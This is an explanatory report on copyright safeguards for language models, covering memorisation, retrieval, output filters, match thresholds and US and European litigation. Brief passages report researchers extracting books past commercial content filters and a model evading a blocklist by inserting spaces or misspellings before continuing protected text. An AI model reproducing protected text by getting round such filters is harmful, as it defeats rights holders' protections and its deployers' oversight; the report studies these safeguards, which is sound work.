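# Declining to answer as a copyright safeguard for language models: what it costs in usefulness and what it gains in reduced risk

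## How models come to copy protected text, and what it means to decline

Copyright abstention is a safeguard for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A system abstains, or declines, when it gives no substantive answer because any such answer would copy too much of a protected work. The model itself may refuse, or a separate filter may read the text and withhold it. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes, for example, a setting in GitHub's programming assistant Copilot that hides any code suggestion matching public code.

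Developers want copyright safeguards because models learn from enormous collections of text, including copyrighted books and news articles, and can sometimes reproduce long passages word for word. Rights holders have sued over this in the United States and Germany. Declining to answer is the bluntest remedy, because it prevents copying whenever the system uses it but leaves the user without an answer.

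### One request, five answers

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested safeguards by giving a model the first 200 tokens of a news article (about 150 words, since a token is a word or part of one) and comparing its continuation with the article's next 200 tokens. One of the articles is a CNN report on a US advisory committee's vote to recommend Gardasil, a vaccine against the human papillomavirus, for boys and young men. The manufacturer, Merck, had presented three clinical trials, and the prompt ends just before the number of people in those trials.

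If a system prints the next paragraphs of a CNN story exactly as published, the user gets accurate text and CNN may lose a reader. How much CNN loses depends on what the reader wanted. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes reproduction from market substitution, which occurs when a copy is close and complete enough for people to take it instead of the original. For someone who only wanted the result of a trial, 150 words of a news story may be enough, but hardly anyone would accept 150 words of a novel in place of the book.

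The model could instead quote one sentence, credit CNN and paraphrase the rest. Search engines already show similar short previews. Wei and colleagues consider these permissible in the United States but doubt that reproducing whole web pages is. The user loses little, and the publisher is credited and may still get a visit.

A full paraphrase goes further and gives the findings without any of CNN's sentences. For most people asking about a vaccine trial, that is as good as the article if the findings are right. In the Gardasil example, Zhang and colleagues' own method, which has a model rewrite copied passages, produced a version whose longest quoted run was 30 characters. But that version included the claim that 70% of vaccinated men had a significant reduction in genital warts, "resulting in an 89% decrease", which makes no clear sense. The rewriting model was given the draft but not the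 article, so it had no way to correct the draft's errors.

Some rights holders object to paraphrase too. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case note *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), a US court refused to dismiss news publishers' claims over "substitutive summaries" from the AI developer Cohere. Book authors have made a similar complaint about ChatGPT's summaries. OpenAI replied by citing an earlier ruling that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

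A model can also invent the missing text. Under four different safeguards, the model in Zhang and colleagues' example completed the broken sentence with more than 7,000 boys and men, with more than 7,200, with 5,400 boys and 23,000 girls and women, and (in the rewritten version) with approximately 5,400 male participants. At most one of these can match what CNN printed. One continuation also quotes a named cancer specialist directly, and a reader cannot tell from the answer whether anyone ever said it. Of the five answers, an invented one serves the user worst because it looks like a correct one. A measure that counts only copied characters would score it as a success. The publisher may disagree, since the court in the Cohere case also let trademark claims proceed over invented articles that appeared under the publishers' names.

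The last possible answer is a refusal, which in Zhang and colleagues' system reads "Sorry, I am unable to respond." It avoids copying and fabrication, but tells the user nothing about the vaccine. A more helpful refusal would name the article and send the user to CNN, which might benefit CNN more than any of the other answers.

### Memory and search

Protected text can enter a model's answer in two ways. One is memorisation, in which the model's weights store training text that users can extract word for word or nearly so. The weights are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly, each time making the model's output a little more like the training examples. The model usually learns general patterns of language this way, but nothing in the procedure ensures this, and it sometimes learns a specific passage instead.

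*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a May 2025 report from the U.S. Copyright Office, describes how researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Given the first word, the model assigned "green" a probability of 20% and every later word a probability above 90%. General knowledge of English would not make "sleep" a likely word after "ideas", so the model must have stored the sentence. Duplicates in the training data, repeated training on the same text and the size of the model all affect how much it memorises.

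Developers and rights holders disagree about how much models memorise. In comments to the Copyright Office, OpenAI called memorisation rare and "a bug, not a feature", and Meta cited a study that put one model's memorisation rate at about 1%. The Office observed that 1% may not be trivial, because the study's training set held over 200 million documents. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that four commercial chat models available in 2025 still held long stretches of copyrighted books, although most of the experiments recovered a tenth of a book or less.

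A model's output can match a book without the model having memorized it. Cooper says researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidence. Matches can also come from the prompt. If a user types "Repeat after me" and then the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, the model can repeat the sentence just by following the instruction. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper makes both objections to this result. The paper counted matches as short as five words, pooled them over a hundred attempts at each excerpt, and used prompts with detailed plot summaries that could leak the book's own phrases. Cooper does accept the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, as genuine memorization.

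The other route also involves copying from the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches the web or a database and places what it finds in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks Claude which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. The model writes search queries, the system fetches the full text of the top results, and the model answers with those articles in its context. It can therefore copy from an article published after its training ended. In October 2026, news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft argued that neither training nor retrieval on their articles is fair use, the US defence for some unlicensed copying, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), an entry in a litigation tracker.

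A safeguard against copying from memory may not prevent copying from retrieved documents, and vice versa. Unlearning, for instance, is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain documents. It changes the weights but does not affect an article that a search tool fetches, so Wei and colleagues class it as a remedy for memorisation only. They make a similar objection to a proposal to train models on permissively licensed text alone and keep everything else in an external database, because the model can still quote protected works when it looks them up. (Developers also cannot be sure that licensed data contain no protected text, since a licensed collection of Reddit posts may include passages that users copied from somewhere else.) Conversely, a filter that keeps protected articles out of search results does not stop the model from reproducing passages already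 in its weights.

Checking the finished answer covers both routes because it works the same way wherever the words came from. But the check requires a copy or an index of the works to compare against, which may not yet include an article published an hour ago.

There is less research on the retrieval route than the number of papers suggests. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems. Of the studies concerned with copyright or ownership, none mainly measured how much protected wording reached the user. Nearly three quarters mainly measured whether an owner could show afterwards that a system had used their collection.

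### Protected words and free facts

Copyright protects expression, meaning the way an author puts something, but not facts. The standard American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a local telephone company, refused to license its directory listings to Feist, which published larger regional directories. Feist used them anyway, and 1,309 of its 46,878 listings were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copying. The Court ruled for Feist, reasoning that nobody creates a fact by reporting it. It included "news of the day" among the facts that anyone may use, but said others may not copy "the precise words used to present them". The opinion gives the example of President Ford's autobiography. Ford could not stop others from repeating its bare historical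 facts, but he could stop them from copying its descriptions of public figures.

Any system is free to repeat the committee's vote, the age range and the trial numbers from the Gardasil story, but not CNN's sentences. Copyright can also protect an original selection and arrangement of facts, so a paraphrase that follows an article point by point in the same order may keep more of the protected material than a count of matching characters would show.

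A good safeguard should therefore suppress the wording and keep the information. Wei and colleagues built their evaluation on this idea. A model that must not recite a particular news article should still be able to say that Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States, even if the article says so. In their tests, unlearning reduced copying but also significantly damaged the models' knowledge of facts in the protected articles and books. Those models are now well out of date, but the problem is partly the goal of unlearning, because a model that behaves as if it had never read an article would not retain what it learned from the article. Zhang and colleagues call complete forgetting "an overkill" for this reason.

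Withholding the source at the retrieval stage can similarly make answers less useful. Liu and colleagues cite one system that dropped retrieved passages unless their similarity to the query fell within a safe range. The system copied less, but its score on a standard measure of overlap with the reference answers also fell, from 0.39 to 0.13.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues showed that a guard can stop a model from copying long passages while leaving many of the facts in them exposed. The guard blocked matching runs of about eight words, which eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens. An attacker who could ask three questions, each adapted to the last answer, still recovered 48.3% of the facts hidden in the documents. Those facts were private, so the guard failed to protect privacy. If the documents had been newspaper articles, the same result would be close to what copyright law requires.

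### A different reason to decline

Most research on models declining to answer concerns reasons other than copyright. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as the refusal to answer a query and give three grounds for it: the question has no answer or is too ambiguous to have one, the model lacks confidence in its response, or the question or response conflicts with human values such as safety, privacy or fairness. In their formal version, a designer scores each ground from 0 to 1, and the system abstains fully if any score is 0.

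The request to continue the Gardasil article passes the first two tests. It is clear and has a correct answer, and a model that has memorised the article can give that answer with great confidence. Confidence is a poor guide to when a model should decline, because high confidence may itself be a sign of copying. In the Chomsky example, the probabilities were high because the model had stored the sentence. A system that abstains only when the model is unsure would stop many invented continuations and let the copied one through.

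Copyright fits better under human values, though it differs from the usual cases in that category. The harm in reproducing a news article lies mostly in copying its wording, so a paraphrase is usually harmless, whereas paraphrased instructions for making a poison are as dangerous as the original. The decision to decline also depends on facts that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Requests for the opening chapters of *Frankenstein* and *Harry Potter* look the same, but only *Harry Potter* is still in copyright, and a new licence can remove the reason to refuse.

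A system that refuses a request over copyright could therefore often give a lawful and useful answer instead, such as a summary of the chapter the user asked for. In this report, abstention means giving the user nothing of substance, so a system that provides the summary has not abstained, even though the user did not get the requested text.

Zhang and colleagues measured how declining affects both copying and usefulness. On *New York Times* articles, their rewriting method left 10.9% of responses with a verbatim passage longer than 50 characters. Declining when rewriting could not fix the response brought this to zero, while the average relevance score fell from 2.9 to 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. But they had trained their model on the same articles they used to test it, and before any safeguard, about a fifth of its responses contained a copied passage of more than 100 characters. Copying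 may be much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI said in an October 2026 court filing that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

That figure comes from a defendant and may well be too low. If it is accurate, a safeguard that wrongly declined one chat in a thousand would turn away about 20,000 of those 20 million chats to stop 24 copies. Zhang and colleagues would reply that a single serious infringement can bring a costly lawsuit, so the average is a poor measure of the danger. A deployer needs to know how much risk and how much usefulness each refusal removes before deciding when refusing is worthwhile.

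## What the law makes of reproduced text and of safeguards against it

Copying a passage can be expensive in the United States even if the copyright owner lost nothing. Under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, the owner can choose statutory damages instead of proving actual losses. The court awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing, the court can award as little as $200. Owners can generally claim these sums only for works they registered before the infringement began or soon after publication.

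Statutory damages are awarded for each work infringed, regardless of the number of copies. If a chatbot prints one song's lyrics to ten thousand users, the owner gets a single award, although the court may choose a higher figure within the statutory range. If it prints ten thousand different songs once each, there can be ten thousand awards. A safeguard therefore saves more in statutory damages by preventing another work from being reproduced than by making an already reproduced work appear less often.

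One lawsuit by music publishers against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, covers 20,517 works, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). Damages would total about $15 million at the minimum award and about $3.08 billion at the maximum. *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*, from the legal news service Law360, describes it as a $3 billion case.

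Settlements can be far below the maximum damages. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over pirated books, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work, according to AI Law Wiki. The settlement does not release claims over AI outputs, so the same authors could still sue if Claude reproduced text from their books.

Plaintiffs often add a claim that the developer removed "copyright management information", such as the author's name or the copyright notice. The statutory award is $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so the number of copies could matter a great deal. But in *Doe v. GitHub*, decided in September 2026, a federal appeals court treated a model's outputs as new works from which nobody had removed anything. Anthropic now relies on that decision, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

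### When a copied passage is fair use

American courts weigh four factors in deciding whether unlicensed copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it was copied and how important that part was; and the effect on the market for the work. No number of words is always safe to copy.

*Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) concerned President Ford's memoir, which the Supreme Court later used as an example in *Feist*. *The Nation* obtained the manuscript before publication and printed an article containing about 300 words of it. *Time*, which had bought the right to publish excerpts, then cancelled its own article and withheld a $12,500 payment. The Court ruled against *The Nation*, partly because the quotations came from the heart of the book and the lost payment was plain evidence of market harm. Three hundred words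 is only about twice the length of the continuations in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

A company whose chatbot prints a song's full lyrics on request would probably do badly on every fair use factor. The company runs a commercial service, a song is a creative work, the user gets all of the lyrics, and the answer replaces a visit to a licensed lyrics site. The company has a much better case if the chatbot quotes one line while explaining what the song is about.

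The best American precedent for a safeguard is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned millions of books and showed searchers snippets of about an eighth of a page. It permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one page in every ten. The plaintiffs' researchers spent weeks running searches and could recover no more than 16% of a book, in scattered pieces. The appeals court found both the scanning and the snippets to be fair use, and the limits on what a reader could see were an important part of its reasoning.

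Judge William Alsup drew on that precedent in *Bartz* in June 2025, when he held that training Claude on books was fair use. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to block such copies. Alsup compared this software to Google's limits on snippets and said that the case would have been different if the outputs had been infringing. He also held that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use.

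In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer. According to the evidence before him, Meta's Llama models would not produce more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books, even when an expert tried to make them. That finding may have depended a good deal on which authors sued. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report extracting essentially all of the first *Harry Potter* book from one Llama model, but nothing from *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey.

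Neither judge ruled that a developer must have a filter or that a filter is enough. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report gave safeguards more explicit credit, concluding that the amount copied in training may weigh less heavily against a developer if effective limits keep the model from outputting protected material. Courts do not have to follow the Office, and it is open to argument how often a filter may fail and still count as "effective."

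Even a few failures may create legal risk. In October 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs, relying on two outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). The ruling only lets the claims proceed, but it supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the average rate of copying is a poor guide to legal risk.

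Chhabria and the Copyright Office both thought that a flood of competing AI-written works could count against fair use, even if none of them copied anything. Lemley and Cooper reply that existing case law rejects this theory. If courts accept it, a filter for copied passages will not help defend against it, because the filter does not reduce this kind of market harm.

### The lyrics lawsuits against Anthropic

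Music publishers have brought several lawsuits against Anthropic in California, and the suits raise different questions about its safeguards. Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed the first in 2023, and it now concerns 499 songs. The two sides soon settled part of it. Under the agreement, Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics, apply them to new models, and investigate failures the publishers reported.

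Because of that agreement, Judge Eumi Lee had to consider only training when she ruled on the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* explains. She refused the injunction in March 2025, finding it overbroad and unnecessary to prevent irreparable harm, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The safeguard had helped Anthropic avoid a court order about future outputs, but the claim for damages over earlier outputs remained.

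The publishers had also tried to hold Anthropic responsible for infringement by its users. Lee first dismissed these claims because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics. She let an amended version proceed in October 2025. The publishers now alleged that Anthropic earned money each time a user requested their lyrics and again each time Claude supplied them, according to *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint* (2025), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The publishers dropped the claims in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its main brief, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

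The remaining dispute is mostly about whether Anthropic itself infringed, in training and in Claude's answers. The publishers say Claude gave users the real lyrics, distorted versions of them, and newly written substitutes. They argue that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are different because the plaintiffs in those cases showed no infringing output. Anthropic replies that the person who types the prompt is the infringer, and that many of the examples came from the publishers' own agents.

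The publishers say Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), while Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. The date matters because a guardrail cannot undo copying that happened before it existed. The publishers have also investigated outputs that the guardrails allegedly failed to stop. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music, Anthropic spar over meaning of court's discovery ruling* (2025) describes a dispute over what the publishers must disclose about 15,000 prompts and outputs and a sample of five million. A deployer that relies on its filter in court should expect opponents to test the filter on a similar scale.

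Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She had not ruled by 24 October. At another hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories also matter for safeguards, because a filter that looks for matching text should catch the real lyrics and may catch a distorted version, but will miss a newly written substitute.

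Concord, Universal and other publishers filed a second suit, over 20,517 works, in January 2026. It mainly alleges that Anthropic used file-sharing software to take books of lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries. Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the part about outputs because the complaint gave no example of Claude reproducing any of the works. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs, but let the publishers amend their complaint. The number of songs matches this suit. Anthropic had not asked the court to dismiss the file-sharing claim against the company, so that claim probably survives.

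Anthropic is using its safeguards more directly as a defence in a separate case brought by the music company BMG. It wants the court to dismiss the output claim for every Claude model released after the first lawsuit began in October 2023. It argues that all six of BMG's examples come from an investigator's 2023 declaration, and that BMG says later models have stronger guardrails. If Lee agrees at or after the hearing on 24 February 2027, a developer that improves its filter could limit its liability for outputs to its older models. Anthropic has not asked her to dismiss BMG's claims over copying for training. Sony Music and Warner Chappell have brought another suit over lyrics and sheet music that Anthropic allegedly scraped from websites and scanned from physical copies, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*.

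### Quotation and copying in Europe

European Union copyright law has a list of specific exceptions rather than a general fair-use defence. The exception closest to a chatbot's quotation is Article 5(3)(d) of the 2001 copyright directive, which allows quotation for purposes such as criticism or review if the work is already lawfully public. The person quoting must name the source where possible, follow fair practice and take no more than the purpose requires.

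The EU's Court of Justice read a further limit into the exception in two 2019 cases, *Pelham* and *Spiegel Online*. A quotation must serve a kind of dialogue with the work, or illustrate or support the quoting person's own point. A chatbot that prints a song because a user asked for it does none of these. An answer that compares two reviews and quotes a sentence from each comes closer, although it is uncertain how the court would apply the idea of dialogue to an automated answer.

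Short passages can also infringe. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that even an 11-word extract could be protected if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. German law presumes that some excerpts of up to 160 characters are lawful, but only on platforms where users upload content.

The most important European ruling on a language model so far is *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which the Munich Regional Court decided in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. The court found that the outputs infringed copyright, and that the models did too because the lyrics were stored in their weights. It rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for the outputs. Anthropic is now making a similar argument in California. The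 court also held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover storing whole lyrics. The decision was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

In the same month, an English court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper point out that the two courts considered different evidence and different kinds of model. Getty had dropped its claim over the generator's outputs before the judgment, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, but it continued its claim over the model.

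Developers who sign the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them. These duties apply even when another company builds the final product. The code sets no maximum quotation length and does not require models to refuse, so a developer could meet the safeguard commitment by rewriting answers. That commitment covers only training content, so it would not apply to an article that a search tool has just fetched.

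### Whether the model is itself a copy

Under the Munich ruling, if a model's weights contain a copy of a song, the developer may have infringed copyright before any user asks for it. A safeguard that declines to answer does not remove that copy.

Under US law, a copy is a physical object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment. American courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights can meet this definition. In an earlier *Kadrey* ruling, Chhabria rejected a related claim that the Llama models were adaptations of the authors' books, calling it nonsensical, according to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*. The argument about copies is narrower, because it concerns only works that the model has memorised rather than every book used in training.

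Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. The first *Harry Potter* book in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is their clearest example. When they gave the model 50 tokens from anywhere in the book, the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly was above 95%. They think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy, or what amounts to a set of instructions for making one. At the other extreme, the model did not reproduce *Sandman Slim* even after thousands of attempts.

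The hard cases are works that a model reproduces perhaps once in a thousand attempts. If the weights contain that one answer, it is difficult to explain why they do not also contain the other 999, which nobody had written before. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to Microsoft Word, which can produce any book that someone types into it but does not contain those books. They tentatively conclude that a work found only through great effort is not fixed in the model. But if every other continuation is far less likely, a standard method that searches for the most probable text may find even a one-in-a-thousand passage every time.

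A system that refuses reliably does not necessarily pass this test, because the test applies to the model and a filter usually sits outside it. The filter makes protected text hard to reach through the system but does not change what the weights contain, so someone with direct access to them might still extract the book with a simple prompt.

Lemley and Cooper offer two ways the filter might still help. The first is the rule that courts ignore trivial copying. Judges have applied it to whole works that appeared so briefly in the background of a film that viewers would hardly notice them. By analogy, a court might ignore a copy that no user can practically reach. Lemley and Cooper think this would be logical, but acknowledge that it would extend the doctrine, and they cite a study of past cases in which the argument usually failed. The second is fair use, since a hidden copy that only helps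 the model write new text has much the same purpose as training.

Either argument would depend on how well the system refuses. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues got past the content filters of all four commercial systems they tested, two of them without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards). Those models are now old, but extraction methods also improve, and text that seems out of reach today may become extractable. Either argument is weaker still for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

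Others think the weights are a copy whenever they hold memorised text. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that memorisation happens during training, so a later output only reveals it. The Munich court took a similar view of the lyrics, and the Copyright Office has said that protected expression stored in weights can count as a copy. On this view, refusals reduce only the liability for outputs. The copyright owner could still claim damages for the model and ask a court to order its destruction, as the *New York Times* has done in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

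Lemley and Cooper are closer to this position than their test suggests. They agree that if a model contains a copy, the copy infringes even if nobody sees it, unless a defence applies. They would prefer infringement to depend only on outputs, but doubt that it does under current American law. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, go further in the developers' favour and argue that courts should not equate memorisation with legal copying. Lemley has represented defendants in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, although he had no clients by July 2026.

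Whether a model's weights count as a copy of a text matters most to a deployer that runs the model on its own servers. Downloading an open-weight model copies the weights, so if they count as a copy of a novel, the deployer has copied the novel too, however well its filter works. A company that sends requests to a model on the developer's servers makes no such copy, so its main legal risk comes from the model's answers.

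### Indemnities that depend on filters

Many business customers have a contractual reason to leave the safeguards on. AI vendors often promise to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output, and several make the promise conditional on customers using their filters. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, announced in September 2023, covers customers who use the guardrails and content filters built into its products. When Microsoft extended the promise to customers building their own applications on OpenAI's models, it added required measures, including tests for copied material.

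OpenAI's business terms from the same period deny indemnity to customers who disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Google Cloud's terms contain a similar exclusion. GitHub tied its indemnity for Copilot to its public-code filter. Vendors revise these terms often, so a customer needs to check the version in its own contract. Under such terms, a company that turns off a filter to spare its users frequent refusals may lose its indemnity for every answer.

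## Setting the line: how much copying, and from which works

Anyone who runs a copyright filter has to decide how long a copied passage can be before the filter acts, and which works to check answers against. Researchers call the length limit the threshold, written τ (tau), and the set of works the protected corpus. A lower threshold or a larger corpus produces more matches, and usually more refusals.

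Suppose a local newspaper has printed this sentence: "Engineers who inspected the bridge in March found cracks in four of its eleven steel hangers and warned that heavy lorries could widen them." It has 24 words, or 140 characters counting spaces. A filter with a threshold of 50 or 100 characters would stop a chatbot from repeating it, but one with a threshold of 150 or 160 would let it through. Companies or researchers have used all four thresholds.

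### Where the numbers come from

In June 2022, GitHub let developers block Copilot suggestions of at least 150 characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). GitHub gives no reason for the number in its current documentation, which describes comparing a suggestion "and the surrounding code of about 150 characters" with its index. On that description, code the developer typed may count towards the match, so the threshold does not precisely measure how much the model copied.

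Copilot's users lose little to the filter. Salva explains in *How GitHub Copilot handles data* that about 1% of suggestions match public code, mostly when a developer has just started a project or file. When a suggestion matches, Copilot discards it and tries the next one in the queue, whereas a chatbot that has written only one answer has no alternative to offer.

Zhang and colleagues used limits of 50 and 100 characters for copied passages. They call these a strict bound and mention Copilot's 150 for comparison, but they do not derive either limit from law. A system that declined to answer whenever a copied passage exceeded 50 characters would have withheld 10.9% of the rewritten *New York Times* responses and 5.6% of the CNN ones. With a limit of 100, it would have withheld 0.0% and 0.1%. A deployer that considers passages between the two limits harmless could rewrite at 50 characters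 and decline only at 100.

Following common practice, a 2023 study by Karamolegkou and colleagues set the line at 50 words, or roughly 300 characters of English. Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, object that common practice does not make copying lawful in Europe. They wanted a limit with some basis in legislation, so they chose the 160 characters that Germany's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021) presumes lawful in user uploads.

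Upload platforms use automatic filters to block works at rights holders' request, and the act tries to keep those filters from blocking too much. A platform must generally leave such short excerpts online until someone has ruled on a complaint. The German legislature therefore had to answer nearly the same question as a chatbot's developer, which is how short a match should be for an automatic system to allow it.

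When it explained the bill to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the government said the limit should cover a typical quotation. Words in a German corpus of 5.6 billion words average 5.99 letters, so 160 characters without spaces allow about 27 words, or one to two sentences. Most software counts spaces, which brings the same 27 words to about 186 characters. A filter set to 160 characters including spaces is therefore stricter than the government intended.

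### Why no length is safe

Mueller and colleagues presume, for their experiment, that any copied passage longer than 160 characters infringes copyright. The German act is less strict. A user who copies more than that loses the automatic presumption that the use is lawful, but can still mark the upload as a lawful quotation or parody.

The act does not protect a chatbot that stays below 160 characters either. The presumption covers user content that combines the borrowed text with other material and takes less than half of the work. The use must also be non-commercial or earn only insignificant revenue. A paid chatbot that prints only a verse fails several of these conditions, however short the verse. Even when the presumption applies, the rights holder can rebut it, and the platform has to pay the author.

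EU law sets no minimum length, as Mueller and colleagues point out. The 11 words in *Infopaq* would fit under most of these thresholds. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court found infringement even in a 15-word passage, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI loses German copyright lawsuit over song lyrics reproduction*. Fifteen German words average about 104 characters with spaces, so a filter set to 150 or 160 would probably have let that passage through.

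A fixed number of characters also works badly for short texts. A filter set to 160 would allow a chatbot to print all of a 150-character poem. The German act avoids this by also limiting quotations to less than half of the work. A user can quote at most 149 characters of a 300-character poem, and the 160-character limit matters only for works longer than 320 characters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could adjust the threshold to the context. A simple start would be to use a fixed limit or half of the work, whichever is smaller.

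Another weakness is that the threshold applies to each passage separately. When Zhang and colleagues' system declined every response with a copied passage over 50 characters, the worst remaining response to a *Times* article still shared 63 of roughly 150 words with the real continuation, counted across all shared sequences.

A very low threshold can also count coincidental matches as copying. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nasr and colleagues that found no coincidental matches longer than about 100 characters in newspaper articles. A longer match is therefore good evidence of copying, while some matches of 50 or 60 characters will be stock phrases or the official names of organisations. A larger corpus probably produces longer coincidental matches, because each added text is another chance for one.

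For news articles, 100 characters is the easiest of these thresholds to defend. It is long enough to exclude most coincidental matches and short enough to catch a single long sentence. Lyrics and poems need a lower limit, which causes more false alarms.

### Copies with small changes

An exact matcher looks for text that is the same character for character. If a chatbot repeats the sentence about the bridge but writes "11" instead of "eleven", an exact matcher finds two matching pieces, of 72 and 62 characters. With a threshold of 100 characters, the filter lets the sentence through, although hardly any reader would notice the difference.

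Many systems remove trivial differences before comparing texts. GitHub removes whitespace, and Zhang and colleagues also standardise punctuation and capital letters. Without such steps, an extra space can hide a copy. Wei and colleagues saw this with a method that stops a model from completing any word sequence on a blocklist. The model often produced an extra space or a misspelling, which avoided the block, and then continued with the protected text.

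Approximate matching also allows for changed words. Mueller and colleagues let a word differ, or be missing from either text, if the two words before it match. Under this rule, "one green apple" is similar to "one green banana", but not to "two green bananas". The sentence containing "11" would count as a single match of more than 130 characters.

The researchers asked seven chat models that were current in early 2024 for passages from 40 popular books, then tested the rule on the answers. Exact matching found 20,811 passages longer than 160 characters. Approximate matching found 31,747, or 52.5% more. Most of the changes were British or American spellings, differences between editions, or single words that the model had left out. The researchers read the most doubtful matches and judged all of them to be real copies. When they allowed two changed words in a row, they began to get false matches.

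The models are now outdated, but different spellings and editions will cause the same problem with any model. There is also a legal reason to count slightly altered text as copying, since German courts treat an altered text as a reproduction if it keeps the original's distinctive character and makes the same overall impression.

A filter can match too loosely. Wei and colleagues' loosest measure compares the meanings of two texts, so it gives a high score to a paraphrase that shares few phrases with the original. Evaluators can use it to find answers that deserve a closer look, but a filter that used it to decline requests would withhold many lawful summaries and the facts in them.

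### The long-quote rate

Zhang and colleagues measure copying by the percentage of responses that contain at least one passage from the corpus longer than the threshold. This is the long-quote rate:

%R>Q(τ) = (100 / N) × Σᵢ 1[response yᵢ contains a passage s from C with |s| > τ]

Here N is the number of responses, yᵢ is the i-th response, C is the protected corpus, and |s| is the length of the passage in characters. The term 1[...] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the responses with a long quotation.

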